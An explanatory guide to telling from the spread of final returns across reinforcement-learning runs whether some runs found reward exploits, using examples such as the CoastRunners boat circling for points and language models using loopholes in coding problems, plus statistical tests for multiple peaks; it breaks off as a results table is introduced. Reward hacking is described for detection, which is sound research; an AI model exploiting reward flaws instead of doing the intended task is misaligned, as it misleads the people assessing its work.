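# Telling from final returns whether some training runs found an exploit

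## Runs, returns and what a pattern in the scores could mean

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot or a set of coding problems, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to high scores more likely in future. Chance affects this process at several points, so researchers repeat the same training a number of times and compare the final scores. Sometimes the scores fall into separate groups, or one is far above the rest. Researchers may then suspect that some of the agents learned to earn points in a way nobody intended. The scores can support part of that suspicion, but someone has to look at the agents' behaviour to check the rest.

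### From rewards to one number per run

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of the AI company's Spinning Up course, gives the standard vocabulary. The agent picks its actions by a rule, the policy. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. At every step the environment gives back a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one attempt from start to end, such as one race, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way:

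$$R = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_T$$

Luck affects single episodes too, since a boat may start in a better or worse position. A run's final return is therefore an average. The researcher ends the training, leaves the policy as it is, lets it play $N$ fresh episodes and computes

$$M = \frac{R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_N}{N}$$

A run is one training process from start to finish, and it yields one value of $M$. Ten runs give ten values, even if each is computed from a thousand evaluation episodes. More episodes make each value more precise but don't increase the number of values.

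The same question arises with evolutionary algorithms, which copy the better candidates in a population with random changes in each generation. A candidate's score, called its fitness, corresponds to the return. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of such experiments, many about candidates that scored well in ways the experiments' designers had not wanted.

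### Why the same code gives different scores

A computer produces "random" numbers with a formula, and the seed is the number that starts the formula. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for a widely used machine-learning library, explains that a program with a fixed seed gets the same series of random numbers each time if nothing else varies. A new seed gives a new series, so anything that depends on chance can come out differently.

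*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) traces the differences between runs to two sources. The network's initial weights are random, so two agents differ before either has seen any data. They then see different data because the environment varies and they take different actions. An agent's actions determine what data it trains on, so small chance differences can grow. An agent that happens to turn left in its early episodes learns mostly about what lies on the left, gets better at earning reward there and turns left more often. *Let's Play Again* (2019) reports that poor initial weights or poor early actions can lead an agent to a local optimum, a policy that every small change makes worse although a much better one exists.

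Runs that differ only in their random seed can have very different returns. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two sets of five and averaged the learning curves in each. The two averages differed so much that a standard significance test gave p = 0.0016, as if two different algorithms had produced them. A wide spread between runs is therefore normal and is not by itself a sign of an exploit.

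Results also vary between training runs of language models. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems that contained loopholes, and noted the training step at which at least half of a model's attempts used a loophole. Repeated runs of the same recipe reached that point at different times. If training ends after some runs have reached it but before others have, some finish as exploiters and others do not, by chance alone. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward objectives with three seeds each and found more variation between runs than between the objectives. For one objective, the measured effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even its sign depended on the seed.

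The seed does not fix everything about a run. PyTorch's documentation warns that identical seeds may give different results on different hardware or software versions. Even on one machine, the software may time several algorithms and choose a different one on each run, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. Saving an odd run's policy is therefore a more reliable way to inspect it later than retraining it from the seed.

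### A boat race with ten runs

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players without needing to finish the race. DeepMind (2020) explains that the reward for hitting targets had changed the optimal policy to going in circles.

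OpenAI's post gives no scores by seed, so the figures that follow are invented. Ten runs of a similar game, which differ only in their seed, have these final returns:

985, 1,010, 1,204, 992, 1,021, 1,189, 978, 1,003, 1,215, 996

Seven of the ten boats finish the race and score between 978 and 1,021. The other three circle for bonus points and score between 1,189 and 1,215. The mean score is 1,059, which falls between the two groups.

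A strategy is a way of earning reward. Two strategies are different if an observer of the behaviour would say they differ in kind, not only in skill. The boats that scored 978 and 1,021 share a strategy, because both race to the finish and one just takes the corners better. The boat that scored 1,204 uses a different strategy. An exploit is a strategy that earns reward through a flaw in the environment, the grader or the reward, without doing the intended task. Deng and colleagues define reward hacking in nearly the same way. The exploit rate $p$ is the probability that a fresh run ends up using an exploit. With three exploits in ten runs, the estimate of $p$ is around 0.3, but ten runs are too few to estimate it precisely.

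Seen purely as optimisation, the circling boats are the successes here, and the seven finishers are stuck in a local optimum.

### Three steps from scores to an exploit

Someone who sees only the ten numbers might reason through three separate claims: the scores fall into groups, so some runs do something different, so some runs use an exploit.

1. The population of scores has more than one group. "Population" means all the scores that the same code would produce with endless new seeds; the ten numbers are a sample from it.
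2. The groups are different strategies.
3. One of those strategies is an exploit.

Statistics on returns can support only step 1. The same ten scores could arise if all ten boats finished the race but three runs learned to steer well and seven never did. Step 1 would then hold, but step 2 would fail. The scores could also arise if the boats behaved as in the original example but the designers wanted a target-shooting game, so that a boat circling the lagoon would be doing what they asked for. Steps 1 and 2 would then hold, but step 3 would fail. A statistical test uses only the ten scores, so it gives the same result in every case and cannot show which one is true.

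Psychologists also infer underlying causes from groups in their data. They test for two peaks because these often result from two mental processes, as Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues note in *Good things peak in pairs* (2013). Two peaks are not conclusive evidence of separate processes in reinforcement learning either. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports two-peaked returns from an algorithm that failed to learn in a fair share of its runs.

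On step 3, the cases that Lehman and colleagues collected include both exploits and legitimate solutions that looked like exploits. Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump, and measured a jump by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some creatures improved their scores nearly tenfold. When Krcah watched them, he saw tall poles with heavy heads that toppled over and swung their feet into the air without jumping. In another experiment, digital organisms had to follow a trail whose end they could not sense, so the researchers expected even the best result to include a small penalty for stepping past it. One run legitimately achieved a perfect score because the organism had evolved a step counter. Babak Hodjat's system produced a solution that seemed to have too few rules to do its job. The experimenters suspected a fault in the scoring, but they tested every possible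 case and the solution was right in all of them.

The unwanted behaviour can also appear outside the top-scoring group. In a simulated swimming task, Henderson and colleagues describe a policy that gets a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing, without properly swimming, while one algorithm averaged 214 on the same task. Henderson and colleagues ask researchers to show the learned policy in action as well as its returns. A low-scoring group may also have simply failed at the task. In a game with a cliff, Patterson and colleagues saw a few agents learn to jump off it immediately, every time, at a heavy loss. That is certainly a different kind of behaviour, but it doesn't exploit anything.

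### When strategies show up as groups

Steps 1 and 2 do go through if the circumstances are right. Write $f_F$ for the distribution of scores among finishing runs and $f_C$ for the distribution among circling runs. The population of scores is then a weighted sum of the two:

$$f(x) = (1-p)\,f_F(x) + p\,f_C(x)$$

Statisticians call such a sum a mixture model and the distributions inside it components. Three conditions decide whether the components become visible as groups.

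- Different strategies earn different returns. If circling also paid about 1,000 points, the ten scores would form a single cluster and the three circling boats would go unnoticed.
- Runs with the same strategy score alike. If finishing boats scored anywhere from 800 to 1,300, the circlers' scores would disappear among theirs, and if finishing boats split into a fast set and a slow set, the scores would form two groups with one strategy behind them.
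- Each strategy occurs in enough runs. If only one run in twenty finds the exploit, ten runs will contain no example of it about 60 percent of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$).

The last calculation also applies to real training. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a small navigation task where about 5 percent of runs ended with very low scores. They calculated a roughly 60 percent chance that ten runs would include none of these low scores. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that with three seeds, the most likely outcome in such cases is a report that describes only the main group of runs.

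Most of these failures hide a real exploit, but one of them, a single strategy that splits into two score levels, suggests a second strategy where none exists. An analyst can check for some of these problems before training starts by estimating the return of each strategy they can think of. In the boat race, the rules fix the points for a target and the time a lap of the lagoon takes, so simple arithmetic gives a rough figure. This doesn't work for strategies nobody thought of, and Lehman and colleagues' collection consists largely of those.

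### Modes, components and outliers

Final returns can form two distinct groups, include one odd score at the edge, or contain a group hidden inside a larger one, and each pattern needs a different method. The example here is a histogram of 100 invented boat runs, with one bar for every 20 points of return.

A mode is a local peak of a distribution. One histogram has a peak near 1,000, no runs around 1,100 and a lower peak near 1,200, so it is bimodal, meaning it has two modes. Patterson and colleagues published a real example from 1,000 runs of DQN, with most runs near −450 and some near −250. With only ten runs, the bar heights vary by chance, so a second peak in the sample may not reflect a second mode in the population.

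Now suppose the targets in the lagoon are worth fewer points, so that circling scores about 1,050, and scores within each strategy vary more, with a standard deviation of 40 points. The histogram then has a single peak just above 1,000 and falls away more slowly on the right than on the left. The distribution has one mode but still has two components, because two strategies still generate the scores. A component is part of an explanation of how the scores arose, and that explanation cannot be confirmed from the histogram alone, since a single strategy with skewed random variation could produce the same shape. Evidence for a second mode is therefore firmer than evidence for a second component, which depends on the shape the analyst assumes for each component.

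In the last histogram, 99 runs form a single peak around 1,000 and one run scored 2,400, with nothing in between. That score is an outlier, an observation far from all the others. It may be the only observed run from a rare component, as when a bug in the Atari game Q*bert raised the best score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. It may equally come from the far end of a single distribution with a heavy tail, in which very extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. A single score has no peak or spread of its own, so the analyst has to judge it by how widely the scores of ordinary runs of the same code usually vary.

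## Recording the scores so that their distribution means something

The way an analyst records final returns can create false groups in the scores or hide real ones. The analyst has to make several of the recording decisions before the first run starts, including whether to save each run's policy so that it can be inspected later.

### One value per run

The exploit rate is measured across training runs, so only another run adds an observation. Ten runs with 100 evaluation episodes each give ten observations, not 1,000, because the episodes in a run all use the same trained network and resemble each other more than they resemble episodes from another run.

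Pseudoreplication means counting related observations as independent. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, gives the example of a student who simulates a million network packets in a single run and claims a sample size of a million. The remedy is to summarise each independent run by one number and compute all statistics across those numbers. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), an early benchmark of Atari games, did this. Each of its 30 trials per game ended with 500 evaluation episodes with learning turned off, and the trial's score was the average over those episodes.

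Pooling episodes from different runs can produce peaks that reflect only the individual networks, or it can hide a real gap between groups of runs. The seven boats that finished the race had averages between 978 and 1,021. If a boat's score varies by only about 2 points from one episode to the next, its 100 episodes form a narrow clump around its own average, and the 700 pooled episodes form several sharp peaks. A test that treats them as 700 independent values will almost certainly reject a single peak. That would be correct for these seven networks, but it doesn't show whether an eighth run would land in one of the clumps. If single episodes vary by 100 points instead, the pooled scores of finishers and circlers overlap, which hides a real gap of about 200 points.

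Whole runs can be related too. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) uses a public collection of 125 language models, with 25 pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds for each. It analyses only one model per pretraining seed, because models that share their pretraining are not independent. Reinforcement-learning runs that start from a few earlier models are related in the same way. If all the runs start from one model, they are independent, but they describe training from that model only. In an evolutionary experiment, the candidates in a population share ancestors, so a whole evolutionary run gives one independent value.

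### How many evaluation episodes are enough

Write $\sigma_b^2$ for the variance between runs, meaning the variance of the averages their policies would reach over endless episodes. Write $\sigma_w^2$ for the variance of single episodes within a run. A run's recorded value $M$, averaged over $N$ episodes, then has the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(M) = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{N}$$

The between-run part reflects real differences between policies and doesn't depend on the length of the evaluation. The within-run part is evaluation noise, which shrinks as $N$ grows. The finishing boats differ from each other with a standard deviation of about 15 points, so $\sigma_b^2 = 225$. Suppose each boat's score varies from race to race with a standard deviation of 100 points, so $\sigma_w^2 = 10{,}000$.

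| Episodes per run | Between-run variance | Evaluation noise | Standard deviation of $M$ | Share due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 10,000 | 101 | 98% |
| 10 | 225 | 1,000 | 35 | 82% |
| 100 | 225 | 100 | 18 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 225 | 10 | 15 | 4% |

Noise makes up less than 5 percent of the total variance once $N$ exceeds $19\,\sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$, which is about 845 episodes here. This is stricter than a large gap requires, since the noise with 100 episodes has a standard deviation of 10 points, far too little to hide a gap of 200. But the analyst doesn't know the size of the gap in advance. The analyst should estimate $\sigma_b$ from runs that probably share a strategy, because including a group of runs that found the exploit inflates it and makes too few episodes look sufficient.

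Both variances can be estimated from the same data. To estimate $\sigma_w^2$, the analyst computes the variance of episode returns within each run and averages it over the runs. Dividing that estimate by $N$ and subtracting the result from the variance of the run values gives an estimate of $\sigma_b^2$. If this is close to zero, the runs differ by no more than evaluation noise, and there is little point in looking for groups.

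*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured how much of the variance in scores between runs was noise, using a task in which agents had to pick up a red ball on small grid maps. The study trained 30 runs with a memory and 30 without, then replayed every finished policy three more times on 64 test maps. For a single evaluation on those maps, noise made up 16 percent of the variance between runs with a memory and 37 percent between runs without. Some maps were harder for every agent, but this didn't distort the comparison because all runs faced the same 64. An analyst can do the same by giving every run the same set of starting positions.

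Extra evaluations were a poor substitute for extra runs. Reveron-Fonseca calculated that detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between the two kinds of agent would take 43 seeds with one evaluation per run and 36 with three.

### Two peaks within a run and between runs

Episode scores are still useful if the analyst records which run each came from. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had each trained model play 100 episodes. The scores had two peaks in two of the games, for a different reason in each.

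In Q\*bert, each model trained with the A2C algorithm had two peaks in its score distribution, scoring sometimes near one level and sometimes near the other. The mean over all games was 2,425.4, which was among the least common scores. Models trained with the other two algorithms did not show this pattern, so the game was probably not the cause. If the ten A2C models divided their games between the two levels in similar proportions, their ten run values would form one group around the mean. Because every run reached both levels, the two peaks are not evidence that some runs found a strategy that others missed. They are still a reason to watch some episodes, since an exploit that works only occasionally can produce the same pattern.

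In Space Invaders, the two peaks appeared only when the researchers combined the models' scores, so the difference was between networks. That pattern can support a claim about different strategies. But there were only ten models, and a histogram of 1,000 games makes the two peaks look much better established than they are. The paper reports scores but not behaviour, so we don't know whether the higher-scoring models played differently.

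### Which score, on which scale

Many Atari agents train on clipped rewards, meaning the software limits each reward to between −1 and 1. Suppose each finishing boat hits 40 targets at 25 points each, for a return of 1,000, and a few runs find a bug that awards 1,000 extra points once per race. Their raw return is 2,000, twice that of the others, but their clipped return is 41 instead of 40, and ordinary variation between runs would hide that difference. Both returns belong in the record, because training increased the clipped return while the game awarded the raw one. Pass marks and overflowing score counters can also split the scores into groups when no run has found an exploit.

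The time limit on an episode also affects the distribution. A boat that finishes the race stops scoring, but one that circles keeps scoring until time runs out. If circling earns 20 points a second, the circling runs end with 1,200 points under a 60-second limit and form a visible second group. Under a 50-second limit they end with 1,000 and merge with the runs that finished. Patterson and colleagues varied the limit for an algorithm on Mountain Car, a task in which a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill. Short limits cut off the worst scores, so the runs looked more alike, and better on average, than they did with a limit of 10,000 steps.

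Researchers often normalise scores to compare games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) rescales Atari scores so that a random player gets 0 and an average human gets 1. This only shifts and stretches the axis, so any separate groups of scores stay separate. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* replaces each score with the fraction of scores in a pool that lie below it, which is useful for averaging across games but discards the sizes of the gaps between scores. If the pool is the ten boats, their scores become 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, up to 0.9. The gap between 1,021 and 1,189 is then as wide as the one between 996 and 1,003.

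A log scale keeps the order of the scores but can change the number of peaks. For example, half of all runs might have a median score of 10 and the other half a median of 300, with the natural logarithm of the score normally distributed in each half with a standard deviation of 1. The logarithms then have two clear peaks, while the raw scores have one, near 4, and their density falls steadily to the right of it. Both pictures are accurate, but an analyst who looks at both and reports the one with two peaks is more likely to report a pattern that arose by chance. Raw returns are the natural default, and logarithms make sense if scores are positive and differ by factors of ten or more.

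### Which point in training

The final return is the score of the last checkpoint, meaning the network's weights when training ends. Some researchers report the best checkpoint's score instead, which biases the result upwards. If a policy doesn't change and each evaluation has noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of ten evaluations will average about 15 points above the true value. Agarwal and colleagues found that the published results for CURL, an Atari algorithm, used the highest of ten evaluations during training. When they scored the older algorithm DER the same way, it scored far above CURL's published results.

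*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) points out that a second, independent evaluation of the chosen checkpoint removes this bias. The choice of checkpoint still affects what the score describes. If a boat circled for a while and later went back to racing, its best checkpoint may show it circling while its last shows it finishing the race. The best checkpoint helps show whether a run ever found the exploit, but the exploit rate as defined here depends on the last checkpoint.

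A return averaged over all of training depends on how quickly a run learned as well as how well it performed at the end. In the hyperparameter benchmark, for example, the returns of 250 DQN runs on a pole-balancing task have two peaks, with about 70 percent of the runs around 20 and the rest around 250. Each value is an average over all training episodes, so a run with a low value may have learned late or not at all.

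Every run should also get the same training budget, counted in steps rather than episodes. In many games a better agent survives longer, so with a fixed number of episodes it gets more training data, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* warns that this can magnify differences between agents. The circling boats would get more data too, because their episodes always last until the time limit. Giving promising runs extra training can also magnify the differences.

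### Keeping every run, and enough to inspect it

A run that ends without a score still belongs in the record. If a power cut stopped the machine, the researcher can repeat the run with the same seed and note the repeat, as Reveron-Fonseca did for two interrupted runs. If the network's weights grew without limit until the program failed, the failure is a result of the training, so the run counts in the total and is marked as crashed. Recording a few such runs as zeros would create a second peak in the distribution that doesn't come from real scores.

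Selecting runs by score does more damage. Henderson and colleagues complained that papers often reported only the top few of several runs. Reporting only the top three of the ten boat runs would leave three circlers and an apparent exploit rate of 100 percent. Removing high outliers could leave no circlers. Readers often cannot check for such selection because published papers don't show the distribution. *SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, found no discussion of multiple runs in 38 of 66 papers.

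Since a seed may not reproduce a run, the record should include the trained weights. Agarwal and colleagues trained DER on Atari games using GPUs, in two sets of 100 runs with the same seeds, and the scores of the two sets were only weakly correlated. Reveron-Fonseca, using a laptop CPU, got identical weights from all six repeated runs. Reveron-Fonseca also saved 21 checkpoints per run, and replaying them took about a minute, compared with five or six minutes for training.

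*BiGym 2.0* (2026), which describes a simulated household robot, reports that resetting the simulator with the same seed did not reproduce an episode exactly, because the robot's controller keeps an internal state. But 20 replays of the same actions from a saved snapshot of both simulator and controller were identical at every step. A useful record of an episode therefore holds the starting state, the actions and the reward at each step, not just the total reward.

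Such records can also show where a difference between runs comes from. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested four seeds of a robot-arm policy called SmolVLA for ten episodes each. The arm failed to start in 8, 7, 4 and 0 episodes, a wider spread than chance would explain (p = 0.001). When it did start, the seeds succeeded at similar rates. Success rates alone would have suggested that some runs had learned the task better.

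### Deciding first, then drawing every run

An analyst who can choose between two reward scales, two checkpoints, and raw or log scores already has eight versions of the same data, and one of them may show two peaks by luck. The most striking result of a search can easily fail to repeat. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on pairs of mathematical skills in both orders. The largest of six differences in score between the orders was 0.062, but two reruns of that comparison gave +0.010 and −0.015.

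Krishnamachari advises choosing one primary metric before the experiment and keeping to it. For final returns, the written plan should also specify the number of runs, the training budget, the checkpoint, the number of evaluation episodes, the scale, how to handle crashes, and the statistical test. Other versions may still be worth examining if the analyst reports them as exploratory.

The first plot should show every run as a dot, with the final return along the horizontal axis and a little random vertical shift so that dots don't cover each other. A histogram's shape depends on the choice of bins. With bins 200 points wide starting at 900, the ten boats give two bars side by side, seven runs and three, and the empty stretch between 1,021 and 1,189 disappears. Bins 10 points wide give nine bars, most of them for a single run. A smoothed density curve has the same weakness. It replaces each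 run with a small hump and adds the humps up, so wide humps merge the two groups and very narrow ones turn almost every run into its own peak. Patterson and colleagues drew such a curve from 1,000 runs, where the width of the humps matters much less than with ten.

A short horizontal bar through each dot, extending two standard errors of the evaluation average to either side, lets the reader compare gaps between scores with the noise in each score. Crashed runs go in the margin, so the plot accounts for every run that started.

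## Testing whether the scores have more than one peak

A dot plot of the ten boats' scores shows a gap between 1,021 and 1,189. Small samples from a population with a single peak also contain gaps, so the analyst needs to know how unusual this one would be if the population had only one peak. A statistical test takes that assumption as its null hypothesis and computes a single number, the test statistic, from the scores. The p-value is the probability that a one-peaked population would produce a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one. If the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance, usually 0.05, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis.

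That probability depends on the shape of the one-peaked population, which is unknown and could be flat, sharply pointed, skewed or heavy-tailed. The tests differ in how they measure a second peak and in which one-peaked population they compare the scores with. The choice of population largely determines how cautious a test is.

### Hartigan's dip test

The dip test works on the cumulative distribution of the scores. Write $F_n(x)$ for the share of the $n$ runs that scored $x$ or less, a staircase that climbs by $1/n$ at each run's score. For a one-peaked population the corresponding curve $G$ gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, defined the dip as the largest vertical distance between the staircase and the one-peaked curve that fits it best:

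$$D_n = \min_{G\ \text{unimodal}}\ \max_x\ |F_n(x) - G(x)|$$

The null hypothesis is that the population is unimodal, and the alternative is that it has at least two modes.

The dip is easy to work out when the runs form two tight groups far apart. Suppose $n-k$ runs score almost exactly $a$, and a smaller group of $k$ runs scores almost exactly $b$, with $b$ higher. The staircase jumps to $1-k/n$ at $a$, stays level across the gap and jumps to 1 at $b$. A one-peaked curve can jump only at its peak. The best place for the peak is $a$, where the larger jump is, so the curve must pass $b$ without jumping. Just below $b$ the staircase has height $1-k/n$ and at $b$ it has height 1, while the curve has practically the same height at both points. The best it can do is pass midway between the two, which leaves an error of half the jump:

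$$D_n \approx \frac{k}{2n}$$

With three circling boats out of ten, the formula gives a dip of 0.15. The actual dip of the ten scores is 0.130, because the scores within each group vary. The formula doesn't depend on the distance between $a$ and $b$, so even if the circling boats scored 1.2 million, the dip would rise only to 0.15.

A lone run far above the others therefore contributes $1/(2n)$ to the dip, or 0.05 with ten runs. Any sample of distinct scores has a dip at least this large, because its empirical distribution function rises in steps of $1/n$. If the other nine runs are evenly spread, the p-value is 1, however high the tenth scored. Otherwise, the dip measures the irregularities among those nine, and the outlier still doesn't affect it.

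Hartigan and Hartigan calculated the p-value by comparing the dip with the dips of samples from a uniform distribution, in which every score between two limits is equally likely. According to R Documentation's *Hartigans' Dip Test for Unimodality*, the software either looks up $\sqrt{n}\,D_n$ in a table or draws new uniform samples, 2,000 by default, and counts how many have a dip at least as large as the observed one. The table was computed from 1,000,001 uniform samples for each listed sample size, according to *Comments on the Unadjusted Dip Test Quantile Table*.

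The uniform distribution is borderline unimodal. It has no real peak, so chance easily produces clumps and gaps anywhere along it. *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (Neville and Brownstein, 2018) reports that Hartigan and Hartigan proved that the uniform distribution gives larger dips in large samples than any other one-peaked distribution with exponentially decreasing tails. According to the notes on the table, it is a "very plausible conjecture" that the uniform distribution is the worst case among all unimodal distributions.

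Final returns rarely have a flat distribution. If they cluster around a typical value, chance dips are much smaller than in uniform samples, so a threshold based on uniform samples is too high. Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal (2019), in *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass*, measured this effect on ten one-peaked distributions, drawing 500 samples of each size. A test at the 5 percent level should reject in about 5 percent of such samples, but the dip test rejected in at most 1.2 percent of samples of 50 and 0.2 percent of samples of 1,000. A rejection is therefore strong evidence of a second peak, but the test also misses many real second peaks. In *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, the manual for the R software, Maechler describes an example with two normal groups of 50 values each, three standard deviations apart, where the result is usually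 not significant although the population has two peaks.

### Silverman's critical bandwidth

Bernard Silverman's test of 1981 uses the smoothed density curve, with one hump per run. Each hump is a normal curve with standard deviation $h$, called the bandwidth, and the height of the smoothed curve at a score $x$ is the average over all runs:

$$\hat f_h(x) = \frac{\varphi_h(x-s_1) + \varphi_h(x-s_2) + \dots + \varphi_h(x-s_n)}{n}$$

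where $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the runs' scores and $\varphi_h$ is the normal density centred on 0 with that bandwidth. As $h$ grows, peaks merge, and with normal humps no new ones appear. The critical bandwidth is the smallest $h$ at which the curve has only one peak. For the ten boats it is about 75 points, five times the standard deviation among the finishers. A large critical bandwidth means that only heavy smoothing removes the second peak.

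Silverman used the smoothed curve of the data at the critical bandwidth $h$ as the comparison population. This curve is just smooth enough to have a single peak. To simulate from it, a program uses a kind of resampling called a bootstrap. It draws $n$ runs at random with replacement, adds normal noise with standard deviation $h$ to each score, and shrinks the results slightly so that their variance matches that of the original scores. It then computes the critical bandwidth of the artificial sample and repeats the process several hundred times. The p-value is the share of artificial samples whose critical bandwidth is at least $h$.

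Peter Hall and Matthew York showed in 2001 that the procedure has two faults. The first is that the bootstrap does not reproduce the true distribution of the critical bandwidth, even in very large samples, so they multiply the observed bandwidth by a correction factor before the comparison. The second, which matters more for training runs, is that the most extreme scores largely determine the critical bandwidth if scores can lie anywhere on the axis. A lone run at 2,400 forms its own peak until the humps are wide enough to reach it, so the critical bandwidth grows with the outlier's distance from the other scores, but the dip does not. Hall and York therefore count only the peaks inside an interval that the analyst specifies.

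The interval should come from the rules of the environment rather than from the scores, because an analyst who has seen the scores can choose an interval that includes or excludes a suspicious group. This is simple for a game with known minimum and maximum scores, but an exploit may well produce scores that fall outside those limits. The Q\*bert bug produced scores around forty times the previous best, and an interval based on ordinary play would have excluded them.

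The correction is available only for testing one peak against more than one, and it is off by default in the R and SAS versions that Neville and Brownstein describe. In simulations by Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues, the uncorrected test almost never rejected the hypothesis of one peak when the population had only one, but it also missed most of the second peaks.

### Excess mass

Excess-mass tests measure how much of the distribution lies above a horizontal cut through its density. For a cut at height $\lambda$, an interval's score is the share of runs inside it minus $\lambda$ times its length. The test compares the highest score for one interval with the highest total for two separate intervals. The statistic $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the two at any $\lambda$, and a large $\Delta$ indicates that the runs are concentrated in two places.

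For the boats, the two natural intervals run from 978 to 1,021, with a length of 43, and from 1,189 to 1,215, with a length of 26. Together they contain all ten runs and score $1 - 69\lambda$. A single interval can cover everything, which scores $1 - 237\lambda$, or only the finishers, which scores $0.7 - 43\lambda$. The advantage of two intervals is greatest where those single-interval scores are equal, at $\lambda = 0.3/194 \approx 0.00155$:

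$$\Delta = 168 \times 0.00155 \approx 0.26$$

The excess-mass statistic is exactly twice the dip of 0.130, as it always is when testing for one peak. The first excess-mass test, by Müller and Sawitzki in 1991, also used uniform samples for comparison, so it was equivalent to the dip test and equally cautious.

Later versions keep the statistic but replace the uniform distribution. Ming-Yen Cheng and Peter Hall showed in 1998 that in large samples the chance distribution of $\Delta$ depends on only one feature of the unknown population, a ratio between the height of its peak and the curvature there. Their test estimates this ratio from the data and simulates from a normal, beta or rescaled Student's $t$ distribution with the same ratio. This works for simple shapes. But with 200 values from one symmetric mixture of three normals, the test gave false alarms 14 percent of the time at the 5 percent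 level, and on several skewed distributions it gave them too rarely.

Like Silverman, Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues simulate from the data's smoothed curve at the critical bandwidth, but they first reshape the curve near its peak to correct its curvature. They need this step because, as samples grow, the critical bandwidth shrinks too fast to guarantee that the original curve's curvature becomes accurate. At the 5 percent level, the test's false alarm rate ranged from about 2 to 9 percent across the ten one-peaked distributions, and it was clearly above 5 percent for only one distribution at one sample size. They also published the test as an R package.

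Their method and Silverman's test can also count peaks. The analyst tests for one peak, then two, then three, and stops at the first number not rejected. These counts are much less reliable than a finding that there is more than one peak. For the thickness of 485 Mexican stamps from 1872, Silverman's test gave p-values of 0 for one peak, 0.04 for two and 0.06 for three, which suggests three peaks under a strict 5 percent rule. Izenman and Sommer knew that the test was cautious, so they applied a looser rule and decided on seven. Their newer method, introduced above, gave four.

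A few stray values can increase the number of peaks a test detects. One simulated population had two tight groups, each with 48 percent of the values, and the remaining 4 percent scattered across the range. Silverman's test at the 1 percent level indicated more than two peaks in 36 percent of samples of 1,000 values. A few training runs in which the boat circles for only part of the race could have the same effect.

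### The bimodality coefficient

The bimodality coefficient is computed from the skewness $\gamma$ and kurtosis $\kappa$ of the scores. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the standardised scores. It is high when some scores are extreme and low when most scores lie about equally far from the mean, as when they form two groups of equal size.

$$BC = \frac{\gamma^2+1}{\kappa}$$

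A uniform distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 9/5, so its coefficient is 5/9, or about 0.556. Analysts usually read a higher value as a sign of two or more peaks. For a sample, Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Polarization*, give a corrected version, where $g$ is the sample skewness and $k_e$ is the kurtosis in excess of a normal distribution's 3:

$$BC = \frac{g^2+1}{k_e + 3\,\dfrac{(n-1)^2}{(n-2)(n-3)}}$$

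The coefficient has no null hypothesis and no p-value of its own. It is also wrong about many distributions, because skewness raises it whether or not there is a second peak. A gamma distribution with shape 0.5 has its only peak at zero and falls steadily from there. Its squared skewness is 8 and its kurtosis is 15, so

$$BC = \frac{8+1}{15} = 0.6$$

which is above the threshold. Every gamma distribution with a shape below 1 gives this false signal, and the exponential distribution, which has shape 1, lands exactly on 5/9. Di Martino and colleagues found the same failure in a simulated sample of 10,000 values that decayed steadily from a single peak. The coefficient classified it as strongly bimodal. Returns with this shape are common when most runs learn little and progressively fewer do well.

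The coefficient can also miss real peaks. Two normal groups of equal size and spread produce two peaks once their centres are more than 2 standard deviations apart, but the coefficient exceeds 5/9 only when the centres are more than about 3.7 standard deviations apart.

A single outlier raises the coefficient more than a real second group does. The ten boats, three of them circling, have a coefficient of 0.63 by the sample formula. If nine runs score almost the same and the tenth lies far away, $g^2$ and $k_e$ both equal 10 and the coefficient is 0.77. Ranking environments by the coefficient would therefore put the one with the lone outlier above the one with the circling boats, while ranking them by the dip would reverse the order.

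### How often each test finds a second peak

Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues also compared the tests on populations with two peaks. One consisted of two groups of equal weight, one narrow and one broad. In another, which resembled a rare exploit, 95 percent of the values formed one group and 5 percent formed a tight second group. The distance between these two groups was 4.7 times the main group's standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of samples in which each test rejected a single peak at the 5 percent level.

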